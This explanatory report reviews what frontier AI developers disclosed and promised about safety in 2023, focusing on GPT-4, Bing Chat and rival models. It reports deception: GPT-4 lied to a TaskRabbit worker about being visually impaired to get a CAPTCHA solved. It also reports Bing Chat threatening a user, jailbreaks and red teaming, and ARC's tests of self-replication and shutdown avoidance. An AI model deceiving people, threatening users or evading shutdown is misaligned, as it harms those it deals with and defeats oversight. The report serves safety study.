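# What frontier AI companies disclosed and promised about safety in 2023, and what could be checked

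## What disclosure, governance and safeguards meant at the start of 2023

Frontier AI developers are companies that build general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few of them released such models to the public in 2023, after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Almost no laws dealt specifically with these models. Outsiders who wanted to know how safe the models were had to rely mostly on the companies' papers, product announcements, policies and promises.

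OpenAI, a San Francisco company under a non-profit board, made ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Microsoft was its largest investor and supplied its computers. Google had done much of the founding research on language models, but at the start of the year it and DeepMind, its sister laboratory in London, kept their strongest models largely to themselves. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, was building an assistant called Claude. Meta, the owner of Facebook, let outsiders download some of its models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies that October. It covered OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, plus six smaller or later entrants: Amazon, which sold models through its cloud service; Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi; Cohere and AI21 Labs, which sold language models to other businesses; Stability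 AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion; and Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of models.

### How developers build and offer a language model

In the *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* of May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive explained that a language model responds to a request by predicting the next likely word, then the word after that, and so on.

The ability comes from training. Developers gather an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, clean it and feed it through the model. The model predicts the next fragment of each passage, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right prediction slightly more likely. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion fragments (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language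 Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Researchers call the resulting model a foundation model because people can adapt it to many uses. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

A model fresh from this stage continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made GPT-3 better at following instructions. The company hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted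 the language model's weights to produce higher-scoring answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI named the resulting model InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the tuned model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should have used only information from a text the user supplied, the share containing invented information fell from 41% to 21%. When the request included an instruction to be respectful, toxic output fell by about a quarter. Two tests of social bias showed no significant gain. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large. The tuning thus made the product pleasant to use and was also one of its main safety measures, and it reflected the judgement of a few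 dozen people.

Developers then decide how much access to give. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels. The first is fully closed systems, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher, which only the developer can study. The second is staged release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied the risks. In the third, the developer hosts the model and people use it through a web page, as with ChatGPT. In the fourth, they use it through a programming interface (an API), on which other companies can build products. The fifth is models that anyone with suitable hardware can download. In the sixth, the training data and documentation are open too, as with BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers worked on. People commonly group these levels into "closed" models, available only through the developer's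 service, and "open-weight" models, which can be downloaded.

### Where safeguards can sit

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. Teams filter it to reduce harmful content and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts. OpenAI staff wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that they had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research artefact and had filtered toxic material from its data less aggressively than they might have. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in *Second Key Update* (2025) that filtering is more promising against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. They also noted that nobody can be sure of catching every harmful document in so large a collection.

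Next, a developer can train the model with human feedback, in which contractors can reward refusals. It can then add filters outside the model, which are separate programs that inspect requests or answers and block some of them. ChatGPT launched with both. OpenAI (2022) warned in the launch announcement that the chatbot would still "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that the filter would miss some unsafe content and block some harmless content.

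A company that keeps its model on its own computers can also choose its customers, limit how much each may generate, watch for abuse and cut off offenders. OpenAI did all of this with GPT-3, which began as a private trial, and by March 2022 the company reported having stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse the model. The abuse included kinds that OpenAI had not expected to be common, such as promotions for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. In June 2022, OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommended much the same practices to the industry in their *Joint recommendation for language model deployment*. The document set no penalty for ignoring its advice and named no one to check whether companies followed it.

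All of these controls depend on security, because they disappear once someone else has the weights. Stability AI meant to offer Stable Diffusion through its own service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman. When a developer publishes the weights on purpose, the only controls that remain are the choice of data and the training, and a user with some skill can undo part of the training.

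Each measure sometimes fails, so developers combine several, a practice they call defence in depth. This helps but doesn't stop every attack. Bengio and colleagues found that in 2025, skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time, even though those safeguards used better methods than anyone had in 2023.

### Telling the public, stopping a release, limiting harm

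Disclosure is what a developer tells the public. Governance concerns who can delay or stop a release, such as a board or safety committee inside the company, or a regulator or court outside it. Safeguards are the measures that limit harm. Companies often discuss all three as "safety" or "responsibility", so readers can easily assume that a company that does well on one also does well on the others.

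A restriction on GPT-3 shows the difference between having a safeguard and disclosing how well it works. OpenAI feared that propagandists would use the model to write long misleading articles, so it capped the length of the text that customers could generate. When it later ran a pilot study with longer outputs, it found that the cap had made little difference to violations of its rules, and it came to suspect that short posts spreading misleading material might be the greater danger. OpenAI reported this in a footnote, without which outsiders would have had no reason to stop counting the cap as a safeguard.

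Solaiman observed in February 2023 that no standards body existed for the release of AI systems and that developers largely made release decisions themselves. OpenAI then had a stronger model that the public had not seen, which had finished training in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI spent months testing and adjusting the model after training, and did not need any public authority's approval to release it.

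### Four grades of support for a safety claim

In 2020, 59 researchers from OpenAI, Google, universities and policy institutes published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). They observed that AI companies had issued many statements of principle, but that people outside a company were "often ill-equipped" to judge whether its conduct matched them. They compared this with air travel, where passengers trust the laws, institutions and technical practices that surround an aeroplane rather than the manufacturer's advertised concern for safety. They thought AI lacked verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. Among other things, they recommended outside audits as an alternative to companies' assessments of themselves.

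A company's claims can be sorted into four grades: the company may have promised something, described it, backed it with published evidence, or had an outsider check it. For example, an invented company, Larkspur, might claim that its chatbot will not help anyone make a chemical weapon.

If Larkspur's chief executive writes only that the chatbot will never give such help, the claim is *promised*. The public knows what the company has committed to, but not how it plans to do it.

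Suppose Larkspur then publishes a page saying that it removed certain chemistry papers from the training data, trained the model to refuse, and runs a filter over every answer. The claim is now *described*. An informed reader can ask good questions, such as whether the filter works in Portuguese, but cannot answer them.

Next, Larkspur reports a test in which chemists wrote 500 dangerous requests and the released version of the chatbot refused 490 of them. The company publishes its scoring rules and a selection of the requests that is safe to make public. The claim is now *backed by published evidence*, and critics can examine the method in detail. But Larkspur still chose the requests, marked the answers and decided whether to publish the result.

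Finally, a university laboratory tests the chatbot with 500 requests of its own, rewords the ones the chatbot refuses, and gets useful help with 60. It publishes the finding without asking Larkspur's permission. An outsider has now *checked* the claim and found a refusal rate of 88%, not 98%. The grades measure how much evidence the public has, not how safe the product is, so a company can receive a higher grade and look worse as a result.

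Outside checks also differ in important ways, including whether the evaluator tested the version that customers use, how long the evaluator had, who paid, and whether the company could veto publication. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that not every important claim can be verified.

The InstructGPT results described above belong in the grade of published evidence. OpenAI recruited the judges and owned most of the requests. It also brought in a second set of contractors who had produced none of the training data, and their preferences were about the same. This makes the finding more robust, but it still depends on the company's own evaluation.

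### What developers had disclosed before 2023

The model card was the closest thing to a standard form. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, similar to the data sheet for an electronic component. The proposal responded to failures discovered only after products were in use, including commercial face-recognition systems that made far more errors on women with darker skin. A card was to state what the model was and wasn't for, how well it performed for different groups of people, what data its makers had used, and what ethical concerns they saw. The paper included example cards for a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments.

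Two features of the proposal mattered later. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide, and said that the card should not oblige a company to reveal proprietary methods, so a developer could withhold a good deal and still claim to have published a card. The format also suits a model with a specific task, such as a smile detector, which developers can test separately on men and women and on older and younger people. It is much less clear what to measure for a system that writes any kind of text.

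OpenAI adopted the practice. It described a *Model Card* (2020) for a summarising model as "inspired by" the proposal, and OpenAI's *gpt-3*, the public repository for that model, held a card too, together with samples of raw output and statistics on the languages in the training data. The fuller disclosure was the research paper. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3's size and the main features of its design, the type of chip they trained it on and the computing power they used. They also listed the ingredients of the training data:

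| Source of text | Size (billions of fragments) | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a scrape of the web, after filtering | 410 | 60% |
| WebText2, pages collected by following links | 19 | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% |

The paper also includes unflattering findings. Brown and colleagues tested 388 occupations and found that GPT-3 was more likely to follow 83% of them with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. They admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. They also reported monitoring forums where fraudsters and propagandists talk for signs of misuse, and finding few experiments with language models and no successful use.

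Outsiders could check some of these disclosures more easily than others. They could repeat the bias tests, at least in part, by sending the same sentences to the model through OpenAI's API. They could not repeat the survey of forums, which the paper describes without publishing the underlying observations. They also could not examine the "two internet-based books corpora", whose contents OpenAI did not list. Microsoft announced in September 2020 that it had licensed GPT-3 exclusively. According to Wikipedia, everyone else could receive output through the API but had no access to the underlying model.

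By the end of 2022 OpenAI was publishing less. The announcement of ChatGPT explains the training method and frankly lists the model's faults, but doesn't give the model's size or the sources of its text. It credits human feedback with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gives no figures for ChatGPT itself. On the scale above, that claim counts as "described", because the only published evidence is for an older, related model. OpenAI withheld even more about GPT-4 in March 2023. The company was not unusual. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 shows that large companies closed more of their systems after GPT-2, and that Google and DeepMind closed the most.

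### The rules in January 2023

At the start of 2023, no law in the United States or the European Union required developers to test a language model for dangerous abilities before release, or to publish the results. The EU's AI Act was still a draft, and other laws aimed at language models came later.

General laws did apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, could pursue any business for unfair or deceptive practices, and a false statement about a chatbot's safeguards might qualify. That gave companies a reason to be accurate in what they published but little reason to publish more, since each additional claim could prove false. The United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law, only state laws such as California's and rules for particular fields such as health. Since 2018, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation had required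 a legal basis for using personal data, including names and biographies scraped from the web for training. These laws were not written for the risks of general-purpose models, but regulators and claimants could use them, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023), noted growing scrutiny from both.

That framework was the US government's main guidance on the subject. Congress had ordered it in a 2020 law, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published it on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions. An organisation should *govern*, by assigning responsibility and building a culture that takes risk seriously; *map* where it will use a system and what could go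 wrong there; *measure* the risks; and *manage* them according to their importance. The framework covers every kind of AI in every industry, and following it is voluntary.

NIST listed the lack of agreement on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the open problems, and warned that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. It also declined to set a level of acceptable risk. Organisations were to follow the limits already established in their sector or profession and, where none existed, to define reasonable ones themselves. Developers of general-purpose language models had no established limits to follow, so under the framework the company that wanted to release a model also decided how much risk was acceptable.

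## GPT-4 and Bing Chat: what was disclosed and withheld, February to March 2023

The public began using GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI announced it. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. Fortune (2023) reported from the launch that the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model more advanced than the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft did not name the model. It said only that Bing Chat combined its own system, Prometheus, with a "next-generation" model from OpenAI, Neowin (2023) later reported.

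### Bing Chat's first weeks

Microsoft first tested the chatbot in a limited preview with selected people in more than 169 countries, according to *The new Bing & Edge*, its post about the first week. Some of them soon posted strange conversations in which the chatbot complained about unfriendly users, demanded an apology and accused one person of numerous lies, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023). When one user turned out to be a journalist, the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Washington Post, cited in Prakash, 2023).

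Another user, Marvin von Hagen, posted the chatbot's confidential list of rules, which included its internal code name, Sydney. The chatbot later called von Hagen a potential threat and wrote that "my rules are more important than not harming you", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.

Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* quotes two explanations from Microsoft. In very long sessions the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes reflected users' tone. The second explanation is plausible, since a model that predicts the next word is more likely to continue a quarrelsome conversation with a quarrelsome reply. But Microsoft described the problem without presenting evidence that outsiders could examine.

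Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges per session and 50 a day, Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reported. The Decoder cited Microsoft figures showing that most users stopped before five messages and only about 1% had sessions of more than 50. Five days later, Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported that Microsoft had raised the limits to six exchanges per session and 60 chats a day, and promised a daily limit of 100. Microsoft also seemed to have added an unannounced restriction, as a reporter found that the chatbot stopped responding to messages that mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About 'Feelings'* (2023).

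These limits kept people away from the conditions in which the chatbot behaved badly, and Microsoft could impose them within days because it hosted the service itself. But it imposed them only after the launch, even though Sydney had already rattled users months earlier, as *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reported. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the required approval, which became public only later.

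OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March. The same day, Microsoft confirmed that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had used "an early version" of GPT-4, GeekWire reported. Microsoft had customised that version for search. The safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-4 focuses on two other versions, so readers could not tell from it how Bing's version would have performed on the same tests.

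### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long, including the safety document, which OpenAI called a system card. It gives GPT-4's results on dozens of school and professional exams, among them a simulated bar exam on which the model scored in the top 10% of test takers. It says very little about how OpenAI built the model, as a comparison with the GPT-3 paper shows:

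| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion weights | Not given |
| Hardware | Type of chip | Not given |
| Computing power for training | Given | Not given |
| Training data | Five sources, with sizes and shares | "Publicly available" data and data licensed from other companies |
| Design and training method | Main features | A Transformer, the standard design, which learned to predict the next word and then received human feedback |

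OpenAI said it withheld the rest because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It did not say which reason applied to which details.

The omissions also limited what readers could learn from the results OpenAI published. For example, OpenAI reported that it had predicted part of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. It used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the error that no amount of added computing power would remove. OpenAI estimated a, b and c from the small models and extended the curve to GPT-4. The published chart shows a close fit, but it gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI used.

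Because OpenAI withheld the training data, outsiders also could not repeat its checks on the exam results. A model may do well on a question because it saw the answer in training, and OpenAI took sensible precautions against this. It looked for exam questions in the training data, scored each exam with and without the ones it found, and reported the lower score. It also disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a well-known set of tests, had got into the training data by mistake, and left BIG-bench out of its results.

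Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the data company Nomic AI, objected that OpenAI was "disclosing *nothing*" about the contents of its training set. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, told The Verge that the reasons for secrecy were "self evident". In a Fortune article (Kahn, 2023), he put competition first. He also told The Verge, in a passage reprinted by Fortune (2023), "Flat out, we were wrong" about OpenAI's earlier practice of sharing its research. He argued that AI would eventually become so powerful that publishing how to build it would be dangerous.

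William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, thought secrecy removed the outside scrutiny that would make the technology safer, while Sutskever thought it kept the technology from people who might misuse it. Falcon warned that such systems could get "super-dangerous very quickly, without people monitoring them", in remarks quoted from VentureBeat in Harrison Dupré's *AI CEO on GPT-4*.

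OpenAI's concerns about competition and safety are both reasonable. A rival could use GPT-4's size and training method to build a competing product, and a reckless developer could use them to build a dangerous one. But neither concern justifies hiding the details from an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential. OpenAI accepted this in principle, writing that it was "committed to independent auditing" and planned to share more technical details with outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. As of March 2023, it had not named an auditor or set a date.

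Outsiders had to guess at the rest. Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, put the model's size at 1.76 trillion weights but also quoted a report by the news site Semafor that put it at 1 trillion. When Bommasani and colleagues scored companies' transparency that October, GPT-4 received 48 points out of 100. Fortune (2025) reported that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority.

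### What the system card covers

OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-4's risks than about how it was built. The system card discusses twelve kinds of risk, including invented facts, social bias, weapons, cyberattacks and the effect of the release on competition between AI companies.

The GPT-4 System Card compares two versions of the model. OpenAI had trained *GPT-4-early* to follow instructions but had added few safety measures. *GPT-4-launch*, the version it released, was trained further to be more helpful and less harmful. The comparison gives readers some idea of what the model could do without its safeguards, which they could not have learned by using the product.

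In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for dangerous or faulty behaviour in GPT-4, a practice known as red teaming. More than 50 people took part, from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. The cybersecurity experts found that the model could explain some weaknesses in computer code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It could also write realistic fraudulent emails when given background information about the target. OpenAI acknowledged that most of its experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the way it chose them probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI companies. It also said that taking part did not mean endorsing the release.

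OpenAI used the experts' findings to train the model further. After training with human feedback alone, the model still sometimes helped with harmful requests and sometimes refused innocent ones. OpenAI therefore had another copy of GPT-4 grade the model's answers. The grader received each answer, a set of written rules and usually the request, then sorted the answer into categories such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or harmful content. During training, the model received a higher score for refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering those it knew to be safe.

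The outside experts worked with GPT-4-early and with forerunners of the launch version. The system card describes adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch that OpenAI's own staff carried out on 10 March 2023, four days before the release. They had also tested several similar versions beforehand. Readers had to take OpenAI's word that the outside experts' findings applied to the released version.

OpenAI disclosed other limits in the card. The card leaves out image input, a prominent topic in the technical report, and custom fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own examples. OpenAI called the card "not comprehensive" and its sample answers "cherry picked" to illustrate particular problems. It had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view, and had not thoroughly tested them in other languages.

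OpenAI also wrote that its safeguards "remain brittle in some cases" and printed examples of prompts that got past them in the launch version. It warned that safety training changes how a model behaves but leaves the underlying abilities in place, so it recommended several layers of protection, including monitoring how people use a model.

OpenAI feared that GPT-4 might intensify the race between AI companies and lead them to lower their safety standards. It asked forecasters with good track records how different release plans would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce it. OpenAI reported the forecast and released GPT-4 anyway. It said that it had already spent six months on safety work, and that the release balanced risk against useful applications and the chance to learn from real use. It did not explain why it had decided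 against a longer wait.

OpenAI has changed the card since March 2023, so the copy on its website is not an exact record of what the company told the public then. That copy mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released months after GPT-4.

### The safety figures and how to check them

OpenAI supported its claims about GPT-4's safety with numbers. Several concern hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent information. OpenAI measured two forms. In "open-domain" hallucination, the model makes a false statement about the world. In "closed-domain" hallucination, the model is supposed to use only a text the user supplied, such as an article to summarise, but adds something the text does not contain.

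| What OpenAI measured | Result for GPT-4 | Source of the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding open-domain hallucination | 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's internal tests |
| Avoiding closed-domain hallucination | 29 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's internal tests |
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | 82% less often than GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's internal tests |
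| Following OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | 29% more often than GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's internal tests |
| Producing toxic text | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 | RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection |
| Rejecting common misconceptions | About 60% accuracy, against 30% for an earlier version | TruthfulQA, a public test |

The 82% is a relative reduction. If GPT-3.5 had responded to 40 of every 100 such requests, GPT-4 would respond to about seven, or about two if GPT-3.5 had responded to ten. OpenAI published a chart of the rates but did not state how many requests it used or how it chose them, beyond calling them challenging. Results on deliberately difficult requests also don't show how often ordinary users would get harmful answers.

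To repeat OpenAI's internal tests, an outsider would need the questions, the exact versions of both models, the settings used to generate the answers, and the grading rules. Ideally, they would also have the answers themselves, to check the grades. OpenAI published a sample of its rules for classifying refusals and released *Evals*, a software framework for building and running tests. Outsiders could therefore run their own tests on GPT-4, but they could not check the results OpenAI reported on its own questions.

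GPT-4's measured improvement depends on which older model it is compared with. In a separate comparison, OpenAI showed people answers to 5,214 user requests without telling them which model had produced each answer. They preferred GPT-4's answers to those of one version of GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of requests, and to those of another version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 61.1%. A claim that GPT-4 is better than "GPT-3.5" by some amount is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version is meant.

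OpenAI measured closed-domain hallucinations partly with human graders and partly with GPT-4. It had also used GPT-4 to find and correct invented details in the training examples meant to reduce these hallucinations. If GPT-4 tended to overlook a certain kind of error, it could have missed that error in both training and testing. The human graders may have caught such errors, but OpenAI did not report the human and GPT-4 grades separately.

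Outsiders could come closest to repeating the last two results in the table, because the questions were public. But a model may have learned from public questions. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had not checked its human-feedback data for overlap with TruthfulQA, the test on which training on that data had produced a large improvement.

OpenAI also published an unflattering result about the human-feedback training that made GPT-4 safer to talk to. The model's confidence in an answer was a good guide to whether the answer was correct before this training, but a much worse one afterwards.

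These figures are published evidence, and GPT-4 was plausibly much safer than its predecessor on what OpenAI measured. But nobody outside the company could confirm the size of the improvement.

### The test of autonomous replication

OpenAI let one outside group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examine a more speculative danger. ARC was a non-profit whose ARC Evals team tested language models for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes, who had previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the team, which later became a separate organisation called METR.

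ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. A language model only produces text, so the team connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the commands it wrote and returned the results. The model could reason in writing before acting and hand parts of a task to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, given a rented server and a small amount of money, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and become harder to shut down. ARC divided the problem into smaller tasks, such as installing another language model on a new server, making a sensible plan, and hiring people online for simple jobs.

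ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Barnes gave an example of its mistakes in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023. When asked to carry out a phishing campaign, which tricks people into visiting a fake website, the model identified the necessary steps but put them in the wrong order, sending the email before it had built the website.

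ARC's staff gave the model a good deal of help. Barnes explained that they sometimes had it generate several options and chose the best one themselves, and sometimes corrected its errors, such as invented facts. They could not fine-tune the model (train it on examples of the tasks), so they tried to remove by hand the mistakes they thought fine-tuning would have removed. The negative result is more convincing because GPT-4 failed even with this help. But their help was an imperfect substitute for fine-tuning, because nobody knew exactly what fine-tuning would have achieved.

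A more serious limitation was that ARC had access to several early versions of GPT-4 but not to the one OpenAI released. The released model could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas had limited the earlier versions. It wrote in the system card that a "reliable judgement" of the launched model's abilities would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. OpenAI released the model without waiting for that work. In the summary near the start of the card, OpenAI wrote more simply that "the current model" was probably not yet able to replicate autonomously. A reader who stopped there could easily have assumed that ARC had tested the released model.

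### What happened on TaskRabbit

One episode from ARC's work became far better known than the result. OpenAI's card briefly described GPT-4 asking a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Vice noted at the time that some details of the experiment were unclear. In the popular retelling, GPT-4 had the idea of hiring a human, deceived the worker and got past the puzzle.

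ARC Evals' own account, *The TaskRabbit example*, describes a much less independent model. GPT-4's opening instructions were to hire a human to create an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. It was also told that it could not solve the puzzles itself because it could not process images or sound. ARC supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name, and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands, clicked the buttons and typed back a description of each page.

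The model wrote the job advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who created the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, the website showed a CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher then deleted the model's reasoning and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 asked the worker for help and received a solution, but the website showed a second puzzle. When the model asked for help again, the worker asked whether it was a robot.

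Nobody told GPT-4 to lie in its reply. It generated reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should invent an excuse, and then it wrote the excuse. The worker solved the second puzzle, and the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip. But the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the solution, and the researcher ended the experiment. OpenAI's summary ends with the worker providing the answer, and mentions neither the hint nor the failure.

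The episode showed that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie, without being told to, when a lie would help it complete a task, but it did not support the popular conclusion that GPT-4 could plan and carry out such a scheme alone. ARC Evals explained that it had allowed researchers to give this kind of help in order to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. That is a reasonable aim for a safety test, but readers of the system card could not have known how much the researchers had contributed.

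### The later pilot study

Later in 2023, ARC Evals published a more systematic study. The researchers built four agents by connecting GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to tools, and gave them twelve tasks relevant to autonomous replication. This time they intervened only to get round a model's refusals, not to help an agent that got stuck. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

The team also tested the launch version of GPT-4, which it had not been able to do before the release. ARC Evals reported that this version completed three more of the twelve tasks than GPT-4-early. The original finding did not change, as the team thought it highly unlikely that casual users could bring these models close to replicating autonomously without fine-tuning them. But the higher score confirmed that tests of an early version could understate what the released one could do. The team also found that the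 quality of the tools and instructions around a model greatly affected its performance, so a result could become outdated even if the model stayed the same.

Other people were already improving those tools. Auto-GPT, a free program that appeared soon after GPT-4, let the model break a large task into smaller ones and work through them. Its author said that the system card's description of ARC's experiments had inspired it. ARC Evals acknowledged this when it explained why it had withheld parts of its own report. This somewhat supports the view that openness carries risks, but the description was in the material OpenAI published to inform people about safety, not in the technical details it withheld.

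## What the other developers published about their models and safeguards in 2023

OpenAI's main competitors also released new models in 2023. Google launched PaLM 2 in May and Gemini in December. Anthropic launched Claude 2 in July, and Meta launched Llama 2 a week later. xAI, which Elon Musk had founded that year, launched Grok-1 in November. The documents they published about these models ranged from a five-row table for Grok-1 to a paper of more than 70 pages for Llama 2.

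### Five models compared

| | PaLM 2 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 | Grok-1 | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Technical report, at launch | Announcement and model card, at launch | Research paper, at launch | Short model card, at launch | Technical report, at launch; expanded later |
| Training data | Types of text, no amounts | Types of source, no amounts | 2 trillion fragments, mostly English; no list of sources | One sentence | Types of material, no amounts |
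| Size | Not given | Not given | 7 to 70 billion weights | Not given until 2024 | Given only for the smallest versions |
| Computing power | Type of chip | Not given | 3.3 million chip-hours | Not given | Type of chip |
| Safety training | Toxicity labels on some training text | Human feedback and written principles | Three methods, explained in detail | Feedback from people and an earlier model | Human feedback and written principles |
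| Risk results at launch | Toxicity and bias | Harmlessness, compared with the previous model | Toxicity, bias, truthfulness and human-rated violations | None | Mostly factual accuracy |
| Outside testers | None named | None named in the announcement | Contractors and vendors, unnamed | Early users, unnamed | Unnamed groups |

Only Meta gave a figure for the computing power it used. Google's report on its later model, *Gemini* (2023), describes the hardware but omits how many chips Google used and for how long, so readers could not work out the total computing power. Google trained Ultra, the largest version, on its own TPUv4 chips, housed in groups of 4,096 across several data centres. A new way of recovering from hardware failures helped raise the share of time the system spent on useful work from 85% to 97%.

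Google had been similarly selective in May. It said in the *PaLM 2 Technical Report* that it was withholding the model's size and design details. It also warned readers not to expect its products to perform exactly as the report described, because products add processing steps and the underlying models may change. Users therefore could not tell from the toxicity and bias results how Bard, Google's chatbot, would behave.

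The companies were also vague about training data. For Gemini, Google listed web documents, books, code, images, sound and video. DailyAI reported that Anthropic trained Claude 2 on websites, licensed datasets and user data. In the Grok-1 model card, xAI wrote only that the training data came from the internet, up to the third quarter of 2023, and from its "AI Tutors", whom it did not describe.

xAI announced that it had developed Grok-1 in four months. It gave the size of an earlier prototype, 33 billion weights, but not of Grok-1 itself. That figure, 314 billion, became public when xAI released the weights in March 2024. Willison, in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted that the company still revealed very little about the training data. The released weights also came from before fine-tuning, so outsiders could not use them to examine the safety of the chatbot that customers had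 been using.

### Safety results before and after launch

*Claude 2* (2023), Anthropic's announcement of the model, reports that it was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses to an internal set of harmful prompts. This figure is hard to interpret. If Claude 1.3 had responded harmlessly to 90% of the prompts, no model could have done so twice as often. Anthropic may have meant that harmful responses fell by half, which in this example would be from 10% to 5%. The announcement doesn't give either model's rate or the number of prompts. It warns that no model is immune from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

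Anthropic trained Claude partly with a method it calls Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles written by the developer. A model also does much of the work, previously done by people, of judging which of two answers is better. Credo AI's *Anthropic Claude* (2023), a profile by a company that sells AI governance software, concluded that the method reduced some risks but that others remained hard to address.

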